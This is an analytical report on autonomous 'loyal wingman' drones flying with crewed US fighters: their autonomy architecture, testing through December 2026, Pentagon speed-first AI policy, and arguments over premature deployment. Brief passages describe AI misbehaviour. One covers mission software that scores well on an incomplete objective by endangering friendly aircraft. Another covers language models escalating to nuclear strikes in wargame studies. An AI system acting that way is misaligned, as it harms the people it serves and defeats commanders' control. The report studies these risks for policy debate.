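# The risks of deploying military AI too early: autonomous drones flying with crewed fighter aircraft

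## How AI-guided drones fly with crewed fighters

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), often called a "loyal wingman", is an uncrewed jet built to fly and fight with crewed fighters. Onboard software steers it under human direction. The United States ordered two designs into production in June 2026, and Australia, Turkey and Britain have their own projects. The American aircraft are still in testing, and the US Air Force expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade.

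A drone flying in formation with a crewed fighter gives the pilot more sensors and missiles, but it also puts a second armed aircraft, controlled by software, close to the pilot's own. Much of the debate over these drones is about how soon to deploy them. Some officials want them in service soon because they fear that rival air forces will otherwise gain an advantage. Critics of early deployment worry that pilots will have to rely on drones whose behaviour in combat nobody has yet measured.

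### Why air forces want them

The first consideration is cost. Military aircraft are expensive to develop, buy and operate, which is partly why the US Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, has said that a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) would cost roughly one-third as much as a crewed fighter. The Air Force has not disclosed what it agreed to pay in June 2026. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* put the first 150 aircraft at US$4.5 billion, or about $30 million each, but that estimate is based on Kendall's target price, so it does not show whether the manufacturers have met that target.

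Little is yet known about the cost of keeping CCAs flying, so the claim that they are cheap rests on their purchase price. In October 2026 Lt. Gen. Linda Hurry, who commands Air Force Materiel Command, said her staff were "just starting to develop the sustainment framework" for the drones, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Air Force just starting CCA drone sustainment planning*. She also described a $14 billion shortfall in spare parts across the Air Force's existing fleet.

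The Air Force can buy more aircraft if they are cheaper. Gen. Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force Chief of Staff, calls this "affordable mass", meaning enough aircraft to matter against a big opponent. Air Force Times reported that the service wants the drones to strike targets, scout, jam enemy electronics and act as decoys that draw fire away from piloted fighters. Using drones as decoys would spare pilots, because a commander can send one where the chance of loss is too high for a crew. The Air Force calls such drones "attritable", which SlashGear, in *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force*, translated as affordable enough to risk in combat.

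### From the pilot's order to the aircraft's movement

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a crewed stealth fighter, directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that the pilot sent the drone high-level instructions rather than flying it by remote control. Onboard software worked out how to carry out the instructions, and the drone performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

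A pilot who wants a drone to patrol a block of sky ahead of the fighter first has to enter the instruction. In an October 2025 test with an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, an F-22 pilot did this on a tablet computer in the cockpit. An executive at General Atomics, the drone's manufacturer, has admitted that handling a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is very hard. SlashGear reported that a second test in February 2026 replaced this setup with software running on the F-22 itself and a purpose-built interface, which the pilot used to order patrols, simulated engagements and route changes.

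The order then travels over the datalink, the radio connection that carries orders and sensor data between aircraft or to the ground. The order is short, with a task, an area and perhaps some limits. If the connection fails, the drone switches to its lost-link behaviour, which engineers and mission planners set before take-off.

On board, the order goes to the mission autonomy, the software that turns a broad order, such as patrolling an area, into manoeuvres and other actions. For the patrol, it must choose a track, a height and speed, a safe distance from the fighter, where to point the sensors, and when to turn for home before fuel runs low. It must revise all of these as other aircraft appear and move.

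The output goes to the flight autonomy, the software that keeps the aircraft stable and on its commanded path. Many times a second, it compares the aircraft's actual attitude, speed and position with the commanded ones and adjusts the control surfaces and engine to correct any difference. These adjustments are the first physical action in the sequence. Meanwhile, the drone's sensors send data back over the datalink, and the pilot can confirm or change the order.

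General Atomics tested the connection between the two layers on its own CCA, the YFQ-42A, using Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the defence company RTX. An operator on the ground sent commands, and according to the company the aircraft followed them accurately for more than four hours. The test is good evidence that the layers exchange data reliably, but weak evidence of how they would perform in combat, where the orders would be broader and the surroundings hostile.

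The layering also affects safety because flight autonomy cannot evaluate whether a path is sensible. If the mission autonomy computes a track through the space that the crewed fighter is about to turn into, the flight autonomy will keep the drone on that track unless engineers have added a separate check.

### Which decisions stay with a person

The Air Force describes CCAs as semi-autonomous. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that, according to the Air Force, the aircraft will not release weapons autonomously, and a human operator who has command and control of the aircraft at all times will decide whether to release them. Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons are also relevant to that decision.

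A person chooses the target as well as authorising the shot, while software flies the drone into position and launches the weapon. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, operations director of the unit working out how to use the drones, has listed "the button I push to say 'target'" among the things that still need to be checked.

Even when a human controls the weapon, the drone's software can influence which targets are attacked. Before anyone can mark a target, sensors and software have to detect an object, track it and display it on a screen, and a pilot many miles away may know little about it beyond what the screen shows. David Alexander, president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, said that the February 2026 test showed the autonomy's ability to use onboard sensors "to make independent decisions" as well as to execute the F-22's commands. Such decisions can determine where the drone goes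 and what it observes, and therefore which objects the pilot can shoot at. Human control of the weapon also does nothing to prevent a collision.

The Air Force has not made clear how many drones one person will manage. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that officials and companies have proposed between three and eight drones per fighter. With eight drones, a pilot who is already flying and fighting would also have to decide whether each of them fires. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that the service risks "drowning people in the data" if it is not careful.

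### Written rules and learned behaviour

"AI-guided" covers two kinds of software that fail in different ways. In rule-based software, engineers specify the behaviour, such as returning to base if fuel falls below a certain level or turning away if another aircraft comes within a certain distance. Other engineers can read the rules, and after an accident an investigator can usually trace the fault to a particular instruction or to a situation that nobody anticipated. The weakness of rule-based software is that air combat produces many such situations.

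Engineers build learned software by defining an objective, expressed as a score, and running the program through a very large number of simulated flights, adjusting its numerical settings after each batch to raise the score. The resulting behaviour is stored in thousands or millions of these settings rather than in written rules, so engineers have to test the program in a given situation to find out what it does. Such software can find effective manoeuvres that no engineer would have scripted, but it can also behave well in every simulated flight and badly in conditions the simulator left out.

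A single aircraft can combine learned behaviour with written rules. For example, a learned program might propose a manoeuvre, and a set of written limits would block it if it came too close to another aircraft. The Air Force's publications do not make clear how far the American drones rely on learned behaviour. Its announcement of the June 2026 contracts uses the term "mission autonomy" throughout, without separating the two types. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the term how much of a CCA's behaviour an engineer could verify by reading its code.

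### One company's software on another's aircraft

The Air Force buys the aircraft and its mission autonomy separately. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting the two, makes this possible. The Mobility Engineering article *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* described A-GRA as a baseline of standard interfaces and reference code from a consortium that includes the Air Force. The consortium also supplies a development kit that software companies use to write particular behaviours. The aircraft manufacturer is responsible for joining the mission autonomy to its own flight autonomy.

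An interface here is an agreed message format. If every mission program uses it to send commands such as "fly to this point at this speed", and every aircraft accepts them, the Air Force can replace the program and keep the aircraft. Northrop Grumman has demonstrated this on a small scale. Its Talon IQ test aircraft flew patrol and engagement manoeuvres on Hivemind, a program from Shield AI, and then switched back to Northrop's own software, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page.

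In February 2026, the Air Force announced that A-GRA worked on both CCAs, with Collins software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44A. Accounts differ slightly on how far testing of the YFQ-44A with Shield AI's software had progressed. The Air Force stated in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that both software companies had begun semi-autonomous flight testing. Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A, said at the time that it looked forward to flying with Shield AI's software "very soon".

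The Air Force has companies compete to supply the drones' software. In June 2026 it admitted six companies to a six-year software contract: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. It funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month contests, and it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, a supplier receives its full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

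This arrangement helps safety by letting the Air Force correct a fault quickly or drop a poor supplier. But a common message format guarantees only that the aircraft can process the commands, and two programs that both comply with A-GRA may fly the same patrol quite differently. Evidence that a drone behaves well with one company's software therefore does not necessarily apply to another company's software, or to a later version from the same company.

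### The American programme up to December 2026

The Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril in 2024 to build the first CCAs. General Atomics' YFQ-42A, now named Vengeance, began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, named Fury, followed in October. The "Y" marks a prototype; the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.

A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, but on 17 June the Air Force awarded production contracts for both types, four months ahead of schedule. Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said the contracts supported a plan to buy over 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade. The Air Force also aims to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and about 1,000 in all. Going from 150 to 500 would mean adding some 350 aircraft in about two years. For fiscal year 2027, the service asked Congress for $2.37 billion, most of it still for research and development.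 A second round of designs, Increment 2, is at the concept stage. Novelly (2026) reported in *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman* that this stage could end by May 2027.

Weapons tests came after the production decision. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In November a YFQ-42A launched the same type of missile from an internal bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). The firings showed that an operator's command reaches the missile and that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly. Because the targets were simulated and the airspace was secluded, the tests could show almost nothing about how the system tells friend from enemy among real aircraft.

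Work with crewed aircraft has moved in small steps. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July, a test unit flew YFQ-44As alongside crewed aircraft in local airspace and practised loading, refuelling and relaunching the drones. By mid-September the YFQ-44A had flown beside F-35 fighters, though Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, noted that a true demonstration of teaming was still to come. The F-22 flight in October went further because the pilot directed the drone, but it still involved only one fighter and one drone.

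Emerald Flag, run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, is the first large exercise for the American CCAs. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida to take part. The plan was to run the whole CCA sequence live for the first time, in a combined attack with two generations of crewed fighters. Bartlett expected a small event that would answer basic questions, such as whether the radio works, and begin to build pilots' trust. The drones had only just arrived at the time of the report, and no results were public yet.

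### Wingman drones elsewhere

Rogoway (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay* that Turkey and Australia had made comparable test firings before the United States did. Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile, whereas neither of the two American tests destroyed a physical object. Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a Boeing design, has fired an AIM-120. These shots prove more about the missile's flight than the American ones do, but they have the same gap, since everyone involved knew beforehand what the target was.

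The MQ-28 also took part in Valiant Shield 26, a large exercise in the Pacific, before the American drones had joined an exercise of that size. The US test unit for CCAs took part, although the MQ-28 is not in the US programme. Britain has unveiled a loyal-wingman programme called Storm Fighter. The Netherlands sent observers to the Creech exercise and is working with the United States on open-architecture systems that would let the two countries' aircraft share data, Military Embedded Systems reported in *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Where allies mix their fleets, a drone will have to recognise and avoid allied aircraft as well as its own country's.

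### What would count as premature

Deployment is premature when a military fields a system before it has evidence that the system's failure rate in realistic combat conditions is one its commanders would accept. By this definition, a drone that enters service in 2028 after demanding trials may be more ready than one that enters service in 2035 after easy ones. Fielding a system without that evidence is premature even if the system happens to have no accidents.

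The acceptable failure rate depends on the type of failure. Commanders buy attritable aircraft expecting to lose some, so they might tolerate a drone that flies into the ground once in several hundred sorties. They would hardly tolerate one that hits a piloted fighter that often. The rarer a failure has to be, the more flying or simulation it takes to show that it is rare enough, so testing for the most serious failures takes the longest.

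By this definition the United States has not deployed CCAs prematurely, because it has not yet deployed them for combat. But it has committed to production before much of the evidence exists. It ordered the aircraft about six months before the first large exercise and about a year before the date planned for choosing the main software supplier. Brig. Gen. Jesse Friedel, who heads the Air Force's operational test centre, has said that his teams can now collect data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process", according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. Early data could make a hurried schedule safer, but data from a few small exercises could also make a decision to field the drones look better supported than it is.

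### How a drone could harm its own side

Friendly fire is an attack on one's own or allied forces. A CCA could commit it, or could destroy a friendly aircraft without firing. The causes arise at different points in the system.

The drone's sensors and software may label a friendly fighter as hostile, and a hurried operator may approve the shot. The drone may also identify the fighter correctly but mispredict where it will turn, and collide with it.

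A fault may instead lie in the objective, even when every component works as built. If engineers train mission software to maximise a score that omits something they care about, the software may score highly by endangering the aircraft it is supposed to protect.

An enemy may jam the datalink, feed the drone false signals about its own position or other aircraft, or tamper with its software before takeoff.

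The last cause is an ordinary software fault, such as a wrong unit, a timing error or an update that nobody tested against an older component. These faults also occur in crewed aircraft, where a pilot may notice them in time. In a CCA fleet, the same mission program may run on hundreds of aircraft of two makes, so a single mistake could appear in all of them on the same day.

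## The case for deploying quickly

Officials who want military AI in service soon do not claim that the software is free of faults. They claim that the United States would lose more by waiting for better software than by using what it has and correcting it along the way. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made that claim official policy. In a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

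Hegseth did not estimate either risk. He presented the comparison as something the department "must accept", so most of the reasons for accepting it have to come from his speeches, his subordinates, and outside supporters of faster adoption.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interpreted his sentence that way and defined alignment as ensuring that "AI systems pursue intended objectives" (CNAS, 2026). In this sense, an imperfectly aligned drone might fly very well but pursue the wrong goal.

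Hegseth may instead have meant that offices should not wait until all their plans match. Elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement between policies, as when he ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his directives. The technical reading is more likely, because he was writing about AI models and their makers use the word in that sense. He was mainly concerned with commercial models and software agents, and gave no sign that he had drones flying beside fighters in mind. But he also told the department's autonomy programmes to "push the pace", so the principle extends to drones.

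### How the policy speeds adoption

Hegseth ordered the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board. The Board may waive "non-statutory requirements", rules the department wrote for itself, and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. It may not waive laws, so tests that Congress requires remain compulsory. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network.

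He also wanted the newest commercial AI models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the job of arranging this went to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which has since become the Super Intelligence Office. The target covers general-purpose models, not the software that flies a CCA. Hegseth separately ordered programme managers to buy modular systems whose parts they can replace "at commercial velocity". This order is more directly relevant to the drones, because the A-GRA standard allows the Air Force to replace a CCA's mission autonomy in this way.

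The AI office must also measure "deployment velocity", rank projects by speed and impact, and report every month. Whether a project keeps its money will depend largely on its usage and "mission impact". Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, speaking at SpaceX's site in Texas on 12 January, said the speed measures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department. None of these measures is a failure rate, although officials could include one in their definition of mission impact. A manager whose budget depends on speed and usage has a reason to field a system early.

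In the same speech Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Treating delay as a risk shifts the burden of proof from those who want to field a weapon, who normally have to show that it is safe, to testers who want more time.

Later in 2026 the department applied the idea to weapons that shoot down drones. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must record their reasons for any refusal and may give temporary approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. These rules mostly remove repeated checks and leave the first one in place.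 If the Air Force adopted them for CCAs, their effect would depend largely on whether a software update counted as a material change.

Some checks remain even when the aim is speed. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

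### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump gave similar instructions to all the national security agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told them to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial technology. He also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with testing to assure this, and kept commanders accountable for their use. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", which is close to what researchers call alignment. Five months earlier, Hegseth had been willing to accept shortfalls in this property. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and ordered standard testing methods within 120 days.

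Commentators disagree about how much this changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Horowitz and Nguyen, gave separate, milder assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" from the Biden administration's policy, and Nguyen thought the Trump administration was treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements.

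The text supports Nguyen's view of what Trump asked for, but it is less certain that the agencies can deliver it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that Trump made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it, a year after Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half. They also attribute the 30-day target for new models to Trump's memorandum, but it comes from Hegseth's.

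### The missed demonstrations

Hegseth's memorandum created seven "pace-setting projects" to prove the approach works. One of them, Swarm Forge, tries out new ways of fighting with AI-enabled systems, but none is for CCAs. He wanted first demonstrations within six months, by early July 2026. In August Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status.

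However, Cameron Stanley, head of the AI office, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that all seven projects had started and that one of them, the chatbot platform GenAI.mil, already had over 1.2 million users. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported plans for a Swarm Forge demonstration in Florida on 22–26 June. Most likely, the department did not show all seven projects, at least in public.

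Even this smaller failure weakens part of Hegseth's case. He blamed rules for the department's slowness, but some projects were late even though the Board could waive those rules. Kane and Chaudhry point to shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and evaluation capacity, which the Board cannot fix by granting waivers. They agree with Hegseth that some procedures are too slow. A single security approval can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model several times.

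### A rival may gain the lead

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, made the fullest argument that military competition is a reason to deploy quickly. In *AI Is Already at War*, Flournoy (2023) predicted that the first military to adopt AI at scale would probably make faster, better-informed decisions and keep its networks working under attack. If China adopted it first, it might be able to fight at a pace that American forces could not match.

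Her example of a war over Taiwan connects this argument to CCAs. China would be fighting near its own territory and could gather its forces easily, while the United States would have to send fewer units over long distances. Large numbers of fairly cheap uncrewed systems alongside crewed fighters could make up part of the difference, but only if they were in service when the war began.

US defence officials have warned that China could try to seize Taiwan as early as 2027, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The Air Force plans to have its first 150 or so CCAs by the end of the decade, so even on the present schedule, most would arrive too late for a war in 2027. Speeding up delivery helps only if war starts between the faster delivery date and the slower one. The value of the time gained also depends on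 how quickly China is fielding its own drones.

### Forces learn by using a system

Hegseth called on the department to "weaponize learning speed" by giving AI to operators, collecting their comments within days and updating the software. Some defects appear only when the intended users do their real work with a system. Stanley's testimony gives the best example, Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software that searched drone video and alerted analysts to possible threats. Stanley said the engineers' original idea was "correct but insufficient", because good detection was of little use to analysts who had to work across eight disconnected screens. Engineers then worked beside the analysts and rebuilt the tools around how the analysts made decisions.

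Drone developers learned a similar lesson from the F-22 pilot's hard-to-use tablet. The Air Force is applying the same reasoning to the equipment people will use to command CCAs. In the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF Completes Key Prototype Evaluations for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, Col. Eric Reagan said that giving operators prototypes for a "swift, combined evaluation" would help speed up fielding.

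These examples make a good case for giving pilots early access to drones in trials, but a weaker one for sending the drones into combat early. Learning from failure works best when failures do little harm and are easy to notice. A collision between a drone and a fighter can't be corrected the way an analyst can correct a wrong label on a video. Combat use also does not necessarily produce the information that engineers need. Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in that campaign were correct.

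### Delay costs pilots' lives

Until drones can take over the most dangerous tasks, pilots have to do them. Hegseth has complained that a "risk-averse culture" keeps the best equipment from American forces (Fox Business, *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*). On this view, an official who delays a drone out of caution transfers the risk to aircrew. The resulting deaths are easy to overlook because investigators will not trace them to a test programme that ran too long.

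The argument can be written as a comparison. Let *q* be the probability that a war breaks out during the extra years of testing. Let *S* be the number of aircrew that early drones would save in that war, and *F* the number that they would kill through collisions and friendly fire. Let *P* be the number that immature drones would kill in peacetime flying over the same years. Early deployment saves lives on balance if

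*q* × (*S* − *F*) > *P*.

Supporters of rapid deployment tend to emphasise *S*, while critics emphasise *F*. If war is unlikely in those years, even a large *S* may not justify the peacetime losses. If *F* is larger than *S*, the drones cause a net loss of life in war as well. Hegseth's memorandum contains no figures for these terms, and *F* is the hardest to estimate without the testing that early deployment would cut short.

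### Jamming makes remote control unreliable

An enemy can stop a pilot from directing a drone by jamming the datalink. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) describes a Pentagon competition for small attack drones in which radio-controlled models lost control under heavy jamming. The winner scored 99.3 out of 100 and took its commands through a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long. A jet drone flying many miles from its controller cannot trail a cable, so its own software has to take over when the radio fails.

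The risk of jamming is a strong argument for letting drones fly, navigate and avoid other aircraft on their own, but it does not show that they should choose targets or fire by themselves. The Air Force has said that a human operator will always decide on weapons release, and a drone that follows this rule cannot fire while jamming cuts it off from the operator. Supporters would have to accept the loss of firepower or give up the rule. Jamming by itself is not a reason to hurry either. A drone that loses its link also loses the pilot who might have corrected its mistakes, so its software needs to be more dependable than that of a drone under constant supervision.

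### Excessive suspicion is also a risk

Some supporters of adoption think critics exaggerate the dangers of AI. Panter warned in *DoD's AI Balancing Act* that "extreme skepticism risks stalling vital technological adoption" and could give less scrupulous competitors an advantage. His main example is the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as advisers in an international crisis.

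He was answering criticism from Rivera and colleagues (2024) in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries and found that the models escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases launching nuclear strikes. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment to find out whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation.

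Elbaum and Panter had one small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries for 14 simulated days from a neutral start. For each country, the model chose from 27 actions, which scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They varied the wording of the prompt and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choices are, and ran the game ten times under each condition.

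| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt lowered the score by only 8%. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per country per game to none. That average amounts to only about six nuclear actions across the original condition's ten games, so the drop to zero is based on few events. Some escalation remained under every condition.

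The experiment shows that earlier results depended partly on how researchers set up the models, which is a fair objection to the view that escalation is unavoidable. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they used one model in an artificial game and did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. A model could lower its escalation score by giving up goals that a real government would want to keep.

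The study provides very little evidence about aircraft. The model read a description of a crisis and picked an action from a list. A CCA has to interpret sensor data, predict where a fighter will turn and move safely within seconds. Advice to consider de-escalation would not correct a faulty sensor reading. An improvement of the same size would not be reassuring either, because cutting collisions with crewed fighters by 57% would still leave 43% of them.

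### Fewer checks, or faster adoption with checks

Advocates of faster deployment disagree about testing. Hegseth wants fewer internal requirements before a new system reaches its users. Flournoy also wants faster adoption, but she wrote that standards of safety and reliability "must remain very high" wherever a military uses AI in applying force, and warned that "rogue systems could even kill U.S. troops". She had been an adviser to Shield AI, which now supplies mission software for CCAs, so her support for adoption may not be wholly impartial, but that connection makes her insistence on safeguards more notable.

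Flournoy would hire more people who can test AI, require suppliers to disclose where their training data came from, and spend more on safety research. She recommends this partly because troops might stop trusting an AI system, and lawmakers might suspend its use, after one very bad decision. A careless start could therefore cause a longer delay than the tests would have. Although Panter is one of the sharper critics of alarm about AI, he also recommends vetting suppliers' claims independently and deploying in phases.

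Kane and Chaudhry would save time on security accreditation, which establishes whether software endangers the network it runs on, by granting provisional approval and monitoring the software afterwards. They would not relax capability evaluation, which establishes whether the system does what its supplier claims and how it fails. A new version of a CCA's mission software could then pass its network checks in weeks, but it would not fly armed beside a crewed fighter until independent testers had measured how often it made dangerous mistakes.

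## The case that hurried deployment makes a state weaker

Critics of hurried deployment argue that a state may become weaker by fielding a weapon before it knows how the weapon fails, and that it may not notice this until it fights the war it was preparing for. They can hold this view and accept that China is a serious rival and that war could come soon.

### How a hidden fault becomes a military weakness

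The Air Force has a smaller crewed fleet than it once had, so it will probably rely on CCAs to carry missiles and fly patrols that crewed fighters would otherwise have to cover. Once war plans depend on these drones, any fault in them weakens the plans too.

The fault then appears in war, perhaps under conditions testers never created, such as dozens of aircraft from both sides manoeuvring in the same airspace under jamming. An enemy may also find it first, by watching exercises or stealing software, and keep it secret until war begins. A fault that the state's own engineers have missed is more useful to the enemy, because pilots can work around one they know about.

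An air force that bought drones instead of fighters cannot get those fighters in the middle of a war, and squadrons that trained with drones have had less practice fighting without them. If commanders ground the drones, the air force may be weaker than if it had never bought any.

Last, operators stop trusting the system. After a drone hits a crewed fighter, other pilots may keep their drones too far away to be useful, even after engineers have fixed the fault.

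Each step in this argument depends on choices the Air Force has not yet made. If it keeps enough crewed fighters to fight without drones, grounding the drones would be expensive but not disastrous. The A-GRA standard may also let engineers replace faulty mission software quickly, although someone would have to test the replacement. Few plans would depend on the first batch of drones, so the argument against it is weaker than the argument against the rapid expansion planned to follow.

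### Superiority is not the same as security

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made a general version of this argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the United States should seek technological superiority, but wrote that "superiority is not synonymous with security". A stronger military deters attacks because enemies fear its response, but that fear does not prevent accidents such as software faults.

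Danzig expected the pursuit of superiority to make accidents more likely. New military technologies are complex and hard to inspect, and they interact with one another in ways their designers did not plan. Rivals soon copy them, often with lower standards and less money for safety. In a war between two drone fleets, each side would face aircraft that it had never been able to test its own against.

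He also gave the example of governments coming to rely on digital networks that were insecure from the start. Their experience suggests that regaining control of a technology after becoming dependent on it is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible". He therefore wanted designers to plan for failure and recovery from the start, and he urged the United States to help its opponents reduce their own accidents.

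Danzig said that nobody could reliably estimate the risks he described. That is a reason for caution, but it also means his case has as few figures to support it as Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum. Danzig does not oppose adopting AI. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed". His two positions are compatible, because a military can be slow to adopt a technology and also careless in controlling it.

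### How belief in a race reduces testing

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher, warned that a government that understood these dangers might still not test carefully if it believed it was in an arms race. He denied that an AI arms race was under way. By the definition he used, military spending in an arms race grows abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year, whereas one estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. That figure is old, but his warning about safety does not depend on it, because states may behave as if they were racing even when they are not.

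Rival air forces may face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. If one air force shortens its tests to field drones sooner, its rival may do the same to keep up. The first may then see this as a reason to hurry further. Both could end up with accident-prone drones and no advantage over each other.

Military habits make hurried deployment easier. Scharre noted that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents caused nearly 32% of all deaths in the force. Commanders who are used to such losses may accept an unreliable weapon if they think it is valuable. They do not know the accident rate of a new technology, and institutional pressure can distort their view of it.

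Slow procurement does not guarantee adequate testing. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment. On the same programme, the Pentagon can move too slowly, as Hegseth complains, and still cut tests short, as Scharre fears.

A CNAS commentary (2019) went further than Scharre did in 2021, claiming that the real danger for each country was rushing to deploy unsafe AI rather than falling behind. Scharre's position is easier to defend. He thought early adopters of AI would probably gain large national advantages, and he wanted the United States to compete while spending more on testing, telling other states how it tests, and avoiding talk of an "arms race".

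Scharre's evidence that rivalry leads militaries to cut tests is mostly indirect. In his main example, the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft, the programme manager blamed the missing tests on a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Hegseth's memorandum, which lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers", is closer to what Scharre predicted, but it does not prove that any weapon has been tested less as a result.

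### A mathematical model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how sensible competitors could end up taking dangerous risks. Their model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they wrote that it could apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

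A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

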